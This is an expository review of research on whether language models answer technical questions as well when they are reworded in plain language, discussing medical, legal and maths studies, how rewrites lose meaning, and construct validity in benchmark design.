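Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested actual plain-language versions of questions. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. They framed the questions positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"), and named the treatment and condition in technical or plain language, such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" or "womb cancer". Reviewers, including a physician and a health communication expert, checked the plain terms, and the team dropped some terms it could not simplify accurately,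 such as "fragile X syndrome".

A separate model classified each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or that the evidence was uncertain. Yun and colleagues then calculated the percentage of answer pairs that agreed, which the table shows.

| Language | Same positive question asked twice | Positive and negative question |
| --- | --- | --- |
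| Technical | 76.1 | 71.5 |
| Plain | 75.5 | 71.9 |

Changing the framing lowered agreement by 4.6 points in technical language and 3.6 points in plain language. The difference between these drops, which is the interaction between framing and language, was not statistically significant, and the reported standard error makes an interaction of more than two or three points unlikely. Plain language by itself didn't significantly change the rate of agreement either.

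But agreement does not measure accuracy here, because the researchers compared technical answers only with each other and plain answers only with each other, and did not check either against a correct answer. If a model always concluded that the treatment worked when the question was technical, and always called the evidence uncertain when the question was plain, its agreement would be 100% in every cell of the table, even though the wording changed its answer every time.

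The abstracts also made the task easier because a model didn't have to recall from the everyday name whether the treatment works. It still had to recognise that "womb cancer" meant the disease in the trials. Yun and colleagues suggest that the shared evidence may be why language made no difference. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have no documents, or may search for them with the patient's own words and find different ones.

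### Whether stronger models lose less

A direct test would give weak and strong models the same technical questions in specialist and plain wording, and compare how much the plain wording lowers their scores. The closest existing results are mixed. Singh and colleagues did not detect a smaller drop in larger models, though the largest they tested had only 24 billion parameters. On Zhang and colleagues' consultation-style cases, GPT-5's score fell less than that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but the traps in those cases may explain the difference. Geißler and colleagues found that colloquial terms in thermodynamics questions lowered GPT-4o's score by at most a few points, even though it got only about half of the original questions right, so a model may not need to master a task to cope with plain wording.

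Studies of rewording in general, not just into plain language, cover more models. Older results gave little reason to expect larger models to be less sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of Llama-2 models in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the larger model also scored higher on average.

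*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, altered in several ways. The table shows how many points some of these models lost on average from the most harmful paraphrase and from the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos or split words.

| Model | Paraphrase | Damaged words |
| --- | --- | --- |
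| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected most of these models, whether strong or weak. The exception was GPT-5, which lost accuracy despite scoring high on the original questions. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may standardise a question's language and so make it easier. A patient's wording would probably make it harder. When questions contained damaged words, the larger Qwen and Llama models did lose somewhat less accuracy than the smaller ones.

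Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness cannot be inferred from average performance, which seems to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues directly. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure robustness. Romanou and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers occurs between versions of the same question rather than between different questions. Suppose a model is always right on 90 of 100 questions and right on half the versions of each of the other ten. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The variance between versions is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53% of the total. By this measure the model looks very sensitive to wording, but its output consistency is 90%. As a model masters a task, the total variance shrinks, and wording can account for a large share of what remains.

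Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might be better at working out what an unusual phrase means. The Qwen3 models in *Same Question, Different Answers* were both more accurate and more consistent when they reasoned at length. The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of change:

- Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points from changes such as typos and missing small words when it answered directly, and 2.4 when it reasoned first, according to Romanou and colleagues.
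- GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points from keyboard errors in its thinking mode, the largest drop of any frontier system in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), though with only 100 questions per task.
- Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to reworded instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that use images to score attempts at a task.

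Changing the language of a prompt is closer to using plain language than typos or image scoring are, because the model has to connect different words with the same medical knowledge. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), the reasoning model o3 was the only model tested whose overall diagnostic score did not depend on the prompt's language. But when Singh and colleagues told their small models to reason step by step about patients' accounts, accuracy rose by about as much in the clinical voice as in the patient voices, and the gap between them did not narrow significantly in any of the 11 models that could follow the instructions. Unlike o3, those models were not trained to reason at length, so a stronger model might still close the gap.

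## Whether the plain version still asks the same question

A wrong answer to a plain version counts against a model only if that version has the same correct answer as the original and enough information to find it. If the rewrite of a medical question dropped the symptom that points to the diagnosis, a good doctor would also do worse. The meaning of any difference in scores between the two versions therefore depends on how well the rewrites preserved the questions.

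How much a few damaged questions lower a score depends on how good the model is. Suppose that a model has accuracy *a* on sound questions, that a share *f* of the rewrites have lost a fact the answer depends on, and that the model guesses on those with probability *g* of being right. Its accuracy then falls by

*f* × (*a* − *g*)

If rewriting damages 10% of four-option questions so that models can only guess, a model with 80% accuracy loses 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.25), or 5.5 points, while a model with 40% accuracy loses 1.5 points. Bad rewriting can therefore make models, especially stronger ones, seem weak at handling plain language.

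In one informal experiment that fits this pattern, GPT-4o shortened the GPQA Diamond questions to about half their length, and the answer options stayed the same. The reasoning model o3-mini's score fell from 75% to 64%, while GPT-4o-mini, which had scored 41% on the originals, lost little. If shortening had made 22% of the questions unanswerable, the formula would give a loss of 11 points for o3-mini, matching the actual result, and 3.5 points for GPT-4o-mini. However, heavier cuts did not cause larger losses, so what GPT-4o removed may matter more than how much. o3-mini may also have memorised some of the original questions.

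### Four ways to change a question

Replacing a technical term with a plain one can remove a threshold. Doctors usually define macrocephaly as a head circumference more than two standard deviations above the average for the child's age and sex. About 23 in 1,000 healthy children meet this definition. "A big head" has no cut-off, and if parents use it for the largest tenth of heads, it applies to 100 in 1,000. Suppose every child with a certain genetic condition has macrocephaly. Learning that a child has macrocephaly then multiplies the odds of the condition by about 43 (1 ÷ 0.023), but learning that the child has a big head multiplies them by only 10 (1 ÷ 0.1). A model should therefore give the condition a lower probability when it reads the plain version.

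Everyday words can be precise. "A head bigger than those of about 98 in 100 children of the same age and sex" keeps the threshold without a specialist term. But it is much longer than the term, and few parents would say it.

**Substituting a similar term.** A rewrite can replace a term with the name of something similar but different, as when a model in Bashir's experiment changed spermine to spermidine. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, gives an example from statistics in which "standard deviation" is rewritten as "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is 3, the variance is 9. If an exam question were changed this way, a model that correctly answered 9 would be marked wrong, because the answer key would still list 3.

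A plain rewrite can give away the answer. A nephrologist is a kidney doctor, so "Which organ does a nephrologist treat?" becomes "Which organ does a kidney doctor treat?" The correct answer is the same, but a model no longer needs to know what a nephrologist does to give it. Rewrites like this raise the score on the plain version, which can hide a real drop on other questions.

Some questions have no plain version because they test the technical term itself. The answer to "What is the medical term for an abnormally large head?" is "macrocephaly", and changing that option to "a big head" would leave the question without a correct answer. Researchers can leave such questions out, as Yun and colleagues did with some terms, but the results then apply only to the part of the field that translates well into everyday language.

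### What simplification removes

Many technical terms have no exact everyday equivalent. Xia, Unde and colleagues (2025), in *JEBS*, examined how human experts had rewritten 400 biomedical abstracts for the public. Of 21,595 changes to difficult terms, 65% replaced the term with a close synonym, 19% explained it, 9% left it out, and 6% used a more general word, such as "surgery" for "pars plana vitrectomy", a type of eye operation.

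Careful human writers therefore chose to give up information in about 15% of cases. This does little harm if the type of surgery is a side issue, but Xia and colleagues point out that it would be wrong in an abstract comparing that operation with another. Exam questions often depend on this kind of detail.

Models also tend to make text vaguer when they simplify it. In *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of medical trials, and annotators trained in linguistics noted information that a patient might miss. They recorded 1,000 losses, or about five per annotator for each abstract. In 74% of these, the simplified text covered the point too vaguely, and the other 26% were outright deletions. For example, one trial found that a form of exercise improved "brachial artery endothelial function", which is how well the lining of the main artery in the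 upper arm works. GPT-4 wrote that it improved "arm function", which sounds like a stronger or more mobile arm.

About 42% of the losses were in the methods descriptions and only 3.5% were in the conclusions, so most of the main findings probably survived. GPT-4 is also an old model now. But a medical exam question is usually more like a methods section than a conclusion, because it is mostly specific details.

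More recent models still change how certain a statement is. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite clinical documents in plain language. Only 34% to 39% of the findings that remained kept their original degree of certainty. Prompting the models to preserve uncertainty raised this to between 43% and 48%. Most of the errors turned a qualified statement into a definite one. Such an error can change the correct answer to a question about what to do next, because a scan that shows "possible pneumonia" may call for another test, while one that shows pneumonia may call for treatment.

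These percentages cover only the findings that an automatic search could match to the original text, at best about half of them. The search looked for the original term or a recognised equivalent, so it may have missed many findings that the models put into everyday words. Those findings could have been more or less accurate than the rest.

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a competition in which biomedical experts judged plain versions of abstracts. The best systems were about as accurate and complete as human writers. But the rules let writers drop sentences that a lay reader would not need, so a version could be good enough for the public and still lack a fact needed to answer a test question.

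### How researchers check for lost meaning

The easiest check is an automatic similarity score such as BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context. Du and colleagues found that BERTScore stayed around 82% for their rewrites, even though the rewrites often changed how certain a diagnosis was. In the experiment with shortened GPQA questions, the author used it to compare a short greeting with a string of random symbols, and the pair scored 0.79 out of 1. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two questions mean the same thing. Ondov and colleagues also found that automatic scores generally agreed poorly with expert judgement.

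Many studies use a language model as a judge instead, and these judges tend to approve almost everything. The judge that Romanou and colleagues used found only five failures in 2,400 altered questions, or 0.2%. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, but because it so rarely found faults, most of the disagreements were probably over faults that people noticed and it missed. If the questions that people checked were typical, they may have objected to several percent of them, far more than the judge did.

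The judge in *AgentRobustBench* decided that none of 196 rewordings changed the intent, although the researchers give "variance measure" as an example of how a word choice can shift meaning. Results also depend heavily on the judge. Mishra and colleagues had two models check the same rewrites, and one flagged 40% as unfaithful while the other flagged a single rewrite.

Asking a model to list what is missing doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4 missed 68% of the losses that Trienes and colleagues' annotators noted. A more systematic method, which split the original into small facts and tested whether the simplified text implied each one, still missed 57%. Some of these misses reflect disagreement about what counts as a loss, since two people who annotated the same abstract rarely marked exactly the same words. A test question allows a clearer standard, which is whether the missing fact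 affects the answer.

People can apply that standard directly. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, five annotators read about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged whether the questions in each pair could replace each other without changing the answer. This should catch a missing number or condition, but the two questions about the nephrologist would pass because they have the same answer. Checkers also need to judge whether the new version is easier.

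Some errors, such as replacing spermine with spermidine, are visible only to someone who knows the subject. *PERCS* (2025), a collection of medical summaries for different readers, has experts compare each summary with the original abstract. Their instructions include a separate category for synonyms that change the medical meaning.

### Entailment checks on 1,200 writing styles

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used entailment to filter rewrites in a wide range of styles. They combined 100 character descriptions with 12 traits, such as being elderly or a native Spanish speaker, to create 1,200 personas. They then had a language model rewrite material from three benchmarks, which test reading comprehension, common sense and data-science programming, as each persona might phrase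 it.

In a second step, the researchers gave a model the rewritten text, a question and the correct answer, and had it check whether the text still entailed the answer. They kept a rewritten text if at least 75% of its questions passed, so up to a quarter of the questions about it could have become unanswerable according to this check.

To choose the checkers, they altered 77 correct answers and counted how often each model accepted the altered version. Qwen3-32B accepted none, and Gemma-3-27B, the checker used for most of the reported results, accepted 13%. This tests whether a checker notices a wrong answer, but the usual problem with a rewrite is that the text no longer supports the correct answer. The two checkers agreed on about 85% of the rewrites. Including the disputed rewrites usually lowered the models' scores, as expected if some of those rewrites were faulty.

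Ten open models then answered the questions. On common sense, Qwen3-32B scored 78% in the quarter of styles where models did best and 73% in the quarter where they did worst. In programming, it scored 18% and 12%. On the reading test, the styles where models did worst had simpler sentences and more expressions of doubt, while those where they did best were closer to academic prose. Fourteen personas were among the worst for most of the models on all three benchmarks, and nine of these were described as "less than high school-educated".

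Rewriting alone can't explain this result, because the best styles were rewrites too. The result suggests that plain writing hurts, but a model that imitates a person with little education may leave out more details as well as use simpler words. For example, in a story about a neighbour who brings the narrator soup, the rewrite in one of the worst styles drops the name of the neighbour's daughter and says she bought her house "a while back" instead of "last October". Questions about the daughter's name or the date can't be answered from the new text.

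The researchers use this story as an example of a model failing even though the text still contains the answer. When asked for the first phrase the narrator learns, the model said "ni hao" (hello), but the intended answer was "thank you". But in both versions, the narrator can already say hello in Chinese before starting to learn more words, so the model's answer is defensible. An entailment check can confirm that a text supports the intended answer, but not that the text rules out other answers.

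This type of check doesn't work for most technical questions. A patient's history doesn't entail a diagnosis unless the reader adds medical knowledge, and a question that tests recall may contain no relevant facts. The checker has to compare the two versions directly instead, as Singh and colleagues did when they looked for every fact from the original case in each retelling.

### Laypeople leave out different facts

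When people write their own questions, there is no original question to preserve. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a pilot experiment on how much legal knowledge affects what people choose to mention. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates each worked through 50 Chinese civil cases. They read about each case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as the plaintiff, describing the case and asking whether the court would support their claims. Each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had identified the most important detail for each point.

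The law students included 86.6% of these details and the others included 68.1%, although their messages were about the same length. Both details appeared in 79% of the law students' messages and only 56% of the others'. Translating a layperson's message into legal terms would not supply a detail the message left out.

The size of this gap is uncertain because each group had only eight people. The law students may also have had an advantage in the memory task, because a fact is easier to remember if you know why it matters. Real plaintiffs don't have to memorise their own disputes, but they may not know which facts matter to a court, and they may leave out facts that hurt their case.

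The main benchmark in *LexPilot* shows how much such omissions can lower models' scores. For each of 432 cases, the researchers created two consultations in a layperson's style, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Models had to predict whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. The score measures agreement with the court's decisions, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes larger errors more.

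| Model | Complete account | Decisive facts missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.646 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.623 | 0.428 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.592 | 0.357 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.504 | 0.350 |

All ten models did worse without the facts. Both accounts use lay language, so vocabulary can't be the reason. Comparing experts' own questions with laypeople's could therefore show a large gap even if models understood everyday words perfectly.

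### Which comparisons isolate vocabulary

A comparison isolates the effect of vocabulary only if both versions of a question give the same facts with the same precision and certainty, and the rest of the text stays the same. Yun and colleagues' questions about clinical trials come closest to meeting this standard, but their study did not measure accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues measured accuracy, but a drug's brand name is not a plain version of its generic name. Geißler and colleagues' thermodynamics questions are a reasonable test of colloquial words, at least where symbols keep the meaning precise.

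The lay translations in the NIH study also changed little besides the terms, but "a big head" is vaguer than "macrocephaly", so any loss in performance combines the effects of unfamiliar wording and missing precision. Singh and colleagues' retellings change other features of the register along with the vocabulary, Bashir's rewrites also change the meaning, and patients' own descriptions also reflect their choice of what to mention.

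## Whether knowing the terminology is part of the skill being tested

Suppose that two versions of a question give the same facts, but one uses the word "macrocephaly" and the other describes a head bigger than those of about 98 in 100 children of the same age and sex. A model gets the second right and the first wrong. The wrong answer is a measurement error if the test is meant to measure reasoning about disease, because the model could reason about the case and only failed to understand a word. But it is a real finding if the test is meant to measure how well a model reads clinical notes, which are full of such words.

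Designers of exams for people have dealt with this problem for decades under the name of construct validity, the degree to which scores support conclusions about the ability a test is meant to measure. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" in its first chapter. The same scores can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so each use of a score needs its own justification. A high MedQA score might show that a model knows a lot of medicine without showing that it can work from a hospital record.

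### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, called the construct, or it can measure something else as well. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick calls the score differences caused by the second problem construct-irrelevant variance. It can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge requires advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when a question contains a stray clue or some test-takers already know the passage.

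A specialist term can make a question harder, as "macrocephaly" does for a model that doesn't know the word, or easier, as the ending of "ampicillin" does for a model that knows nothing else about the drug. A model that saw an exam question in training has an advantage like that of a test-taker who already knows a passage on the test.

Messick calls deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American maths teachers' standards treated it as part of a broader ability called mathematical power. Messick also says that if a score only has to predict performance on a task that requires reading, reading belongs in the test. The *Standards* chapter applies the same idea to employment tests, where vocabulary more complex than the job requires may be a source of irrelevant variance.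 This implies that vocabulary the job does require is fair to test.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of construct can matter. Suppose a model would answer a share *r* of the questions correctly if it understood all the words. It understands the specialist terms in a share *t* of the questions, and the everyday phrases in a share *u* of the plain versions. If it fails whenever it doesn't understand the wording, it scores *t* × *r* on the specialist version and *u* × *r* on the plain one. With *r* = 0.80, *t* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.85, the scores are 76% and 68%.

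The right figure is 80% if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning about disease, and both versions understate it. If it is meant to measure the ability to answer questions in professional language, 76% is correct and the model's trouble with everyday phrases is irrelevant. The calculation is too strict, since models can often answer without understanding every word, but it does show that a plain version doesn't automatically measure pure reasoning, because it replaces one vocabulary requirement with another.

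### Simplified maths questions

The closest human precedent comes from American schools, where students who are still learning English take maths tests in English. For *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*, Abedi and Lord (2001) gave 1,174 eighth-grade students maths problems from a national assessment, some in the original wording and some in simpler language. Students scored slightly higher on the reworded problems. Those in low-level and average maths classes benefited most, and English learners and poorer students also benefited more than others.

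A higher score doesn't prove that the simpler test is better, since the rewriting could have made the maths easier. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that help students whom language holds back but not others. *Rethinking Standardization* (2025), a review of research on changes to standardized tests, traces how this rule developed. Fuchs and Fuchs proposed a looser version in 1999, which allows everyone to gain as long as the students held back by language gain more, a pattern known as a differential boost.

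*Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 2,839 students in grades 7 and 8. About half of the students in each class got the original maths questions and the rest got simplified ones. According to Education Week (2010), simplifying the questions had the largest effect on English learners, a smaller effect on other students with weak language skills, and almost none on students with good language skills. This is roughly the pattern that the rule requires. WestEd, which ran the trial, says that the simpler language did not change the maths being tested.

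The rule isn't a complete test of fairness. *Rethinking Standardization* cites an earlier review by Sireci and colleagues, who pointed out that if everyone gains from a change, the original conditions may have been needlessly hard for everyone. A large gain for the target group can also mean that the change removed part of what the test was meant to measure. When someone read the questions aloud, students with disabilities gained 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests but only 0.13 on maths tests. Students still have to do the maths when a problem is read to them, but hearing a passage spares them some of the reading, which may be the skill being tested. Simplifying medical terms could likewise raise a model's score most on the questions that were meant to test knowledge of those terms.

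#### Effect sizes across studies

Other research has found smaller or less consistent benefits than the trial suggests. The table shows three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, on all kinds of help for English learners, including extra time, translation, dictionaries and simplified language. They are by Kieffer and colleagues (2009), Li and Suen (*The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners*), and, most recently, Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez (2020, *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*). The results for Kieffer and colleagues come from the summary in the 2020 paper. Effects are in standard deviations.

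| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average effect | Most notable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kieffer and colleagues | 11 | 0.04 | Only English dictionaries and glossaries helped (0.18) |
| Li and Suen | 19 | 0.16 | Students with little English gained 0.57 |
| Rios and colleagues | 26 | 0.16 | No single kind of help had an effect reliably above zero |

An effect of 0.16 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and an effect of 0.57 would move them to about the 72nd. The evidence for simplified language on its own is weak. Kieffer and colleagues did not find it among the changes that helped, and four newer studies reviewed by NCEO, an American centre for research on testing, had mixed results on whether it raised scores. Few schools use it. Only one of the state testing programmes that Rios and colleagues examined allowed simplified questions in maths, and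 none allowed them in reading.

Glossaries, the human equivalent of an added explanation, did better, perhaps because they keep the original word. But *Experimental Study on the Effects of Linguistic Simplification* describes an earlier test with 1,200 fourth-grade students in which neither a glossary nor simplified language made a significant difference overall. The students with the highest scores benefited most from the glossary, perhaps because a definition is of little use to a student who can't solve the problem even after understanding the words.

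These small effects don't show that technical vocabulary matters little, because the rewriters generally kept mathematical terms. They were trying to remove language unrelated to maths, such as an unfamiliar everyday word or a long sentence. Replacing "macrocephaly" is more like removing "hypotenuse" from a geometry question.

*Language Factor in Mathematics Assessments* (2015) compared how sixth-grade students did on questions written with mathematical terms, expressions and equations and on the same questions written as word problems. The word problems were easier. If the test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, the formal version underestimated some students. If it is also meant to measure reading mathematical notation, which most maths courses teach deliberately, the formal version exposed a weakness that the word problems didn't test. Which of these the test should measure depends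 on what the school wants to know, so the experiment can't settle it. The word problems may also have been easier for another reason, such as a familiar setting that helped students check whether their answers made sense.

### Learning a concept before its name

A classroom experiment in cell biology suggests that understanding an idea and knowing its name are partly separate in people. McDonnell, Barker and Wieman (2016), in *Concepts first, jargon second improves student articulation of understanding*, assigned first-year university students a reading before a lecture. According to Faculty Focus, one class read the textbook passage and the other read a version that replaced selected technical terms with everyday language. The second class learned the terms in the first three minutes of the lecture. Both classes then had the same lesson and took the same test.

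The two classes, each with about 230 students, did equally well on four multiple-choice questions. On two questions that asked for written answers, the class that met the concepts first gave 1.5 and 2.5 times as many correct arguments as the other class. The main comparison included only students who said they had done all the reading, and those who finish a plain passage may differ from those who finish a difficult one.

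The experiment studied learning rather than testing, so it doesn't show that exams should avoid jargon. The researchers wanted students to learn the terms eventually, because biologists need those terms to communicate. For benchmarks, the more useful result is that written answers revealed a difference in understanding that the multiple-choice questions missed. Most of the evidence on how wording affects models comes from multiple-choice tests, which could miss similar differences.

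### What carries over to models

The distinction between a construct and the language of a test applies to models as well as people, but plain language may not make questions easier for models. Students know everyday English better than the language of exams, so simpler words should rarely make a question harder for them. A model learns both "macrocephaly" and "a big head" from text, and it may not know the everyday phrase better. Singh and colleagues' small models did worse on patients' accounts than on clinical ones. If the construct is medical reasoning, plain wording adds irrelevant difficulty for such models.

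The rule about fair changes can still be useful if researchers know which models have trouble with the terms. Explaining "macrocephaly" should help models that don't know the word and make little difference to models that do. If it helps both groups equally, the explanation may have given away part of the answer, or the original question may have been unclear to every model.

Schools can identify English learners by testing their English separately. There is no standard equivalent for models, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends directly testing any knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, then adjusting the scores. In the invented example above, a vocabulary test would show that the model understands the terms in 95% of the questions, and dividing its score of 76% by 0.95 would recover the 80%. In practice the correction would be rough,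 because a model that knows a term's definition may still not know what the term implies in a particular case.

### Testing medical terms separately

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, built two tests that measure knowledge of medical terms separately from medical reasoning. In the understanding test, a model is given an extract from a patient's record and picks the definition of one term from five options. The wrong options are real definitions of other terms, chosen to be as similar as possible to the right one without being near-duplicates. In the identification test, the model classifies a term in a record as jargon or not jargon. The prompt defines jargon as terminology that a layperson is unlikely to understand.

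The table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with UltraMedical, a version of it trained further on medical text. It gives the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Understanding | Identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model | 76.1 (73.8–78.2) | 58.8 (57.0–60.6) |
| Medical model | 74.1 (71.8–76.3) | 53.1 (51.3–54.9) |
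| Guessing | 20 | 50 |

The medical model did worse on both tests, but the two-point difference in understanding could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the extra training brought no visible improvement in understanding medical terms. This is still surprising, because extra medical training can raise exam scores substantially. Gallifant and colleagues tested two medically trained versions of Llama-3-8B, and both scored at least 20 points more than the standard model on exam questions. Those were different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can do better on exams without understanding the terminology better.

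The difference in identification is too large to be chance, but it probably isn't a difference in knowledge. The medical model was much more likely to call a word jargon. Of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms it called jargon, while 196 of the 197 items that only the general model got wrong were jargon it failed to recognise. Keng and Sun raised the medical model's score by three points without teaching it anything, mainly by reducing the influence of the parts of the network that favoured the answer "jargon".

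Some of the model's answers may have been wrongly counted as mistakes. Both the jargon and the ordinary terms came from a list of words that medical experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to a non-medical dictionary definition. This made "addiction" and "tablet" ordinary terms, so a model that called them jargon was counted as wrong even though it agreed with the experts who had marked them as hard.

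The understanding test is more relevant to benchmarks. After a correction for guessing, the general model knew about 70% of the definitions, so an 8-billion-parameter model could plausibly lose points on medical exams because it doesn't know some of the terms. The 70% figure may be too low, since a model could know a term well enough to make a diagnosis and still confuse two very similar definitions. Keng and Sun tested only one pair of small models, and larger models probably know more of the terms.

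### What medical exams assume about the test-taker

Medical exams use professional language partly because the people who take them have spent years learning it alongside medicine itself. A student who understands "costovertebral tenderness" has probably also examined patients who had it. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that licensing exams are indirect signs of readiness in people, but that there is no compelling reason to think the same holds for models. Yet 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models used benchmarks based on such exams.

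*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) tested three assumptions behind these exams: that a correct answer comes from applying knowledge rather than remembering the answer, that a test-taker will answer the same question consistently when its form changes, and that a test-taker will notice when none of the options is right. Eight models, from 8-billion-parameter ones to OpenAI's o1, answered altered versions of questions they had originally got right.

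- **Shuffled options.** Most large models kept giving the right answer, but small ones often didn't, which the researchers take as a sign that they had memorised answers.
- **True-or-false versions.** The model saw a proposed answer and judged whether it was correct. Results varied between models, and many became less consistent when the other options were missing.
- **No correct option.** When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, all the models often chose a wrong option instead. When the prompt only told them to say so if no option was correct, most gave the right response less than 40% of the time.

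Wen and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to retain large amounts of medical knowledge but can usually apply what they know, while models retain a great deal and apply it unreliably. If so, a question that mainly checks whether the test-taker knows a difficult term is a better test of a person than of a model. But the study had no human participants, so it did not test the claim about people. It also used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so any inconsistency could only count against them.

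None of these changes affected the vocabulary. Wen and colleagues do suggest automatically replacing clinical terms with synonyms, to stop models from relying on memorised questions. That would test whether a model depends on a particular term, but the question would still use professional terms.

### Keeping professional wording

The best argument for keeping professional wording in a benchmark is that many tasks people want models to do use it. Hospital records and contracts are full of specialist terms, and a model that misreads them is of little use for summarising or checking those documents, even if it can reason well about a plain version. Removing the terms would leave out part of the skill being tested, which in Messick's scheme is as serious a fault as adding an irrelevant one. A plain version may also be less precise.

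This argument supports testing models on realistic professional language, which exams don't always use. MedQA's questions are in tidy prose, but real clinical notes use the abbreviated style that was hardest for Mishra and colleagues' probes. A high MedQA score is therefore limited evidence that a model can read a hospital record, even though both use medical terms.

Alaa and colleagues propose matching exam questions with the records of real patients who have similar conditions, to see whether models that do well on the questions also diagnose the patients correctly. In their first experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks. The same method could settle part of the dispute about wording. If scores on the professional version of the questions predict performance on patient records better than scores on the plain version do, the terminology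 is worth keeping in benchmarks meant to predict that performance.

### Removing professional wording

The best argument for removing technical terms from benchmark questions is that most benchmark scores are used to support much broader claims. A developer who announces that a model has expert-level medical knowledge is claiming more than that it understands questions in the style of a licensing exam. If the claim is about knowledge of disease, points that depend on recognising a word are irrelevant. A model may lose such points because the word is obscure, or gain them because the ending of a drug's name reveals its class. Removing the terms would also make it harder for models to recognise old exam questions.

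Benchmark developers often leave it unclear which claim they want to support. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found that 78% had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53% had any evidence of construct validity. Most of the abilities tested were composites of several skills, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. "Medical reasoning" is one such composite, since it may or may not include knowing the terminology.

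The argument for removing specialist terms is weaker for models than for people. In schools, it depends on students understanding simpler words at least as well as difficult ones. This is uncertain for models, so a plain version may remove one irrelevant difficulty and add another. Rewording can also damage the question in ways that are hard to detect. On present evidence, it is better for a medical knowledge benchmark to keep the specialist terms and test separately whether models understand them. A low score on the vocabulary test would mean that the main score may understate the model's reasoning.

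Adding a short explanation next to each technical term is a reasonable compromise when a question is meant to test reasoning and not the meaning of the terms. It keeps the precision of the original and resembles the glossaries that helped English learners.

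## What scores on expert wording say about use by non-experts

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers questions that experts wrote. What a person concludes or does after using the model depends on more than the model's knowledge. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child with macrocephaly. The parent might never mention the child's head, might describe it as "a bit big", or might read the right diagnosis in the reply and dismiss it. Only the second is a problem of wording, and the other two could occur even if the model understood everyday language perfectly.

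### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured both kinds of result on the same cases. They ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults chosen to resemble the national population.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on which of five options the patient should choose, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

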